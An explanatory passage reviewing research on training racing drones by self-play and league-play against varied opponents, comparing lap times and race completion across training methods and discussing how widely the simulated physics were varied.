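In self-play, agents learn by driving or competing against copies of themselves. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) applied it to driving. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites that work in support of training against varied opponents, so that an agent learns to handle more than one kind. The paper tests the idea on racing drones that fly at up to 22 metres per second.

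In their method, called league-play, four simulated drones race together and one of them learns. Three-quarters of the time, its opponents are earlier versions of itself, and otherwise they come from a fixed group of 20 other policies. Four of these were trained to fly alone and ignore other drones, which makes them unusually dangerous opponents. The other 16 are versions of four drones that learned together, saved at various stages of their training.

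Geles and colleagues compared this with several other kinds of training in 64,000 simulated races:

| Training | Average lap | Result in mixed races |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | crashed in most races |
| Always with the same three partners | 5.02 s | unreliable against unfamiliar opponents |
| Against earlier versions of itself | 5.06 s | completed about 80% of the race |
| League-play | 4.96 s | completed the most |

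The last two rows give the most direct evidence about widening the range of opponents. Adding unfamiliar and reckless opponents made the drone safer and slightly faster. But the test races included the same kinds of opponents as the league, which gave league-play an advantage.

A second test removed that advantage by making each policy race against copies of itself. With four drones, policies trained by league-play and policies trained against earlier versions both completed about 90 per cent of the race. With more drones than in training, the league-play policies did better, although their completion rate fell to 56 per cent with eight drones. The drones that always trained with the same partners avoided those partners almost perfectly, but completed only about 60 per cent of the race against copies of themselves. They had learned to deal with particular opponents, just as the robots trained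 against a single adversary had.

Training against varied opponents seems to slow the drone only slightly in typical cases. League-play added 0.03 seconds, or 0.6 per cent, to the average lap compared with training alone. On a real track, the league policy finished all 13 of its solo trials, and its best time for three laps from a standing start was 16.07 seconds, compared with 17.11 for a Swiss national champion. In races of four real drones without a human, it completed 91 per cent of the course on average. Geles and colleagues did not report real flights by the policy trained alone, so the real trials cannot show how much training against varied opponents slowed the drone.

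### Winds, motors and masses

A free-floating balloon steers mainly by rising or sinking to find a wind blowing the right way, so a change in the wind can change its best action. In 2020, Bellemare and colleagues trained controllers for stratospheric balloons on altered winds. Altering a wind record does not necessarily exaggerate variability, because the record may be wrong.

Geles and colleagues varied the physics of their simulated racing drones modestly, changing thrust, motor torque, drag and inertia by up to 10 per cent either way and mass by up to 5 per cent. The real drones had a stated mass of 220 grams, give or take 3, so the simulated range of 11 grams either way was nearly four times as wide as the stated one, though still small relative to the drone's weight. They also added a delay of up to 40 milliseconds, during which a drone at full speed travels almost 0.9 metres. They justified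 the variation by differences between drones, complex airflow and communication delays, which makes it closer to ordinary randomization than to exaggeration.

Some of the training was easier than reality. Opponents were invisible and impossible to hit at first, and the gates started at twice their normal size, so the drones learned to fly before they faced the most difficult conditions. One mid-air collision in ten did not end the episode, which let the agent practise recovering from contact.

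Geles and colleagues did not test other physical ranges, so the drones' success cannot show that 10 per cent was the best choice. Ferede and colleagues compared several widths on real drones, which is better evidence on that point.
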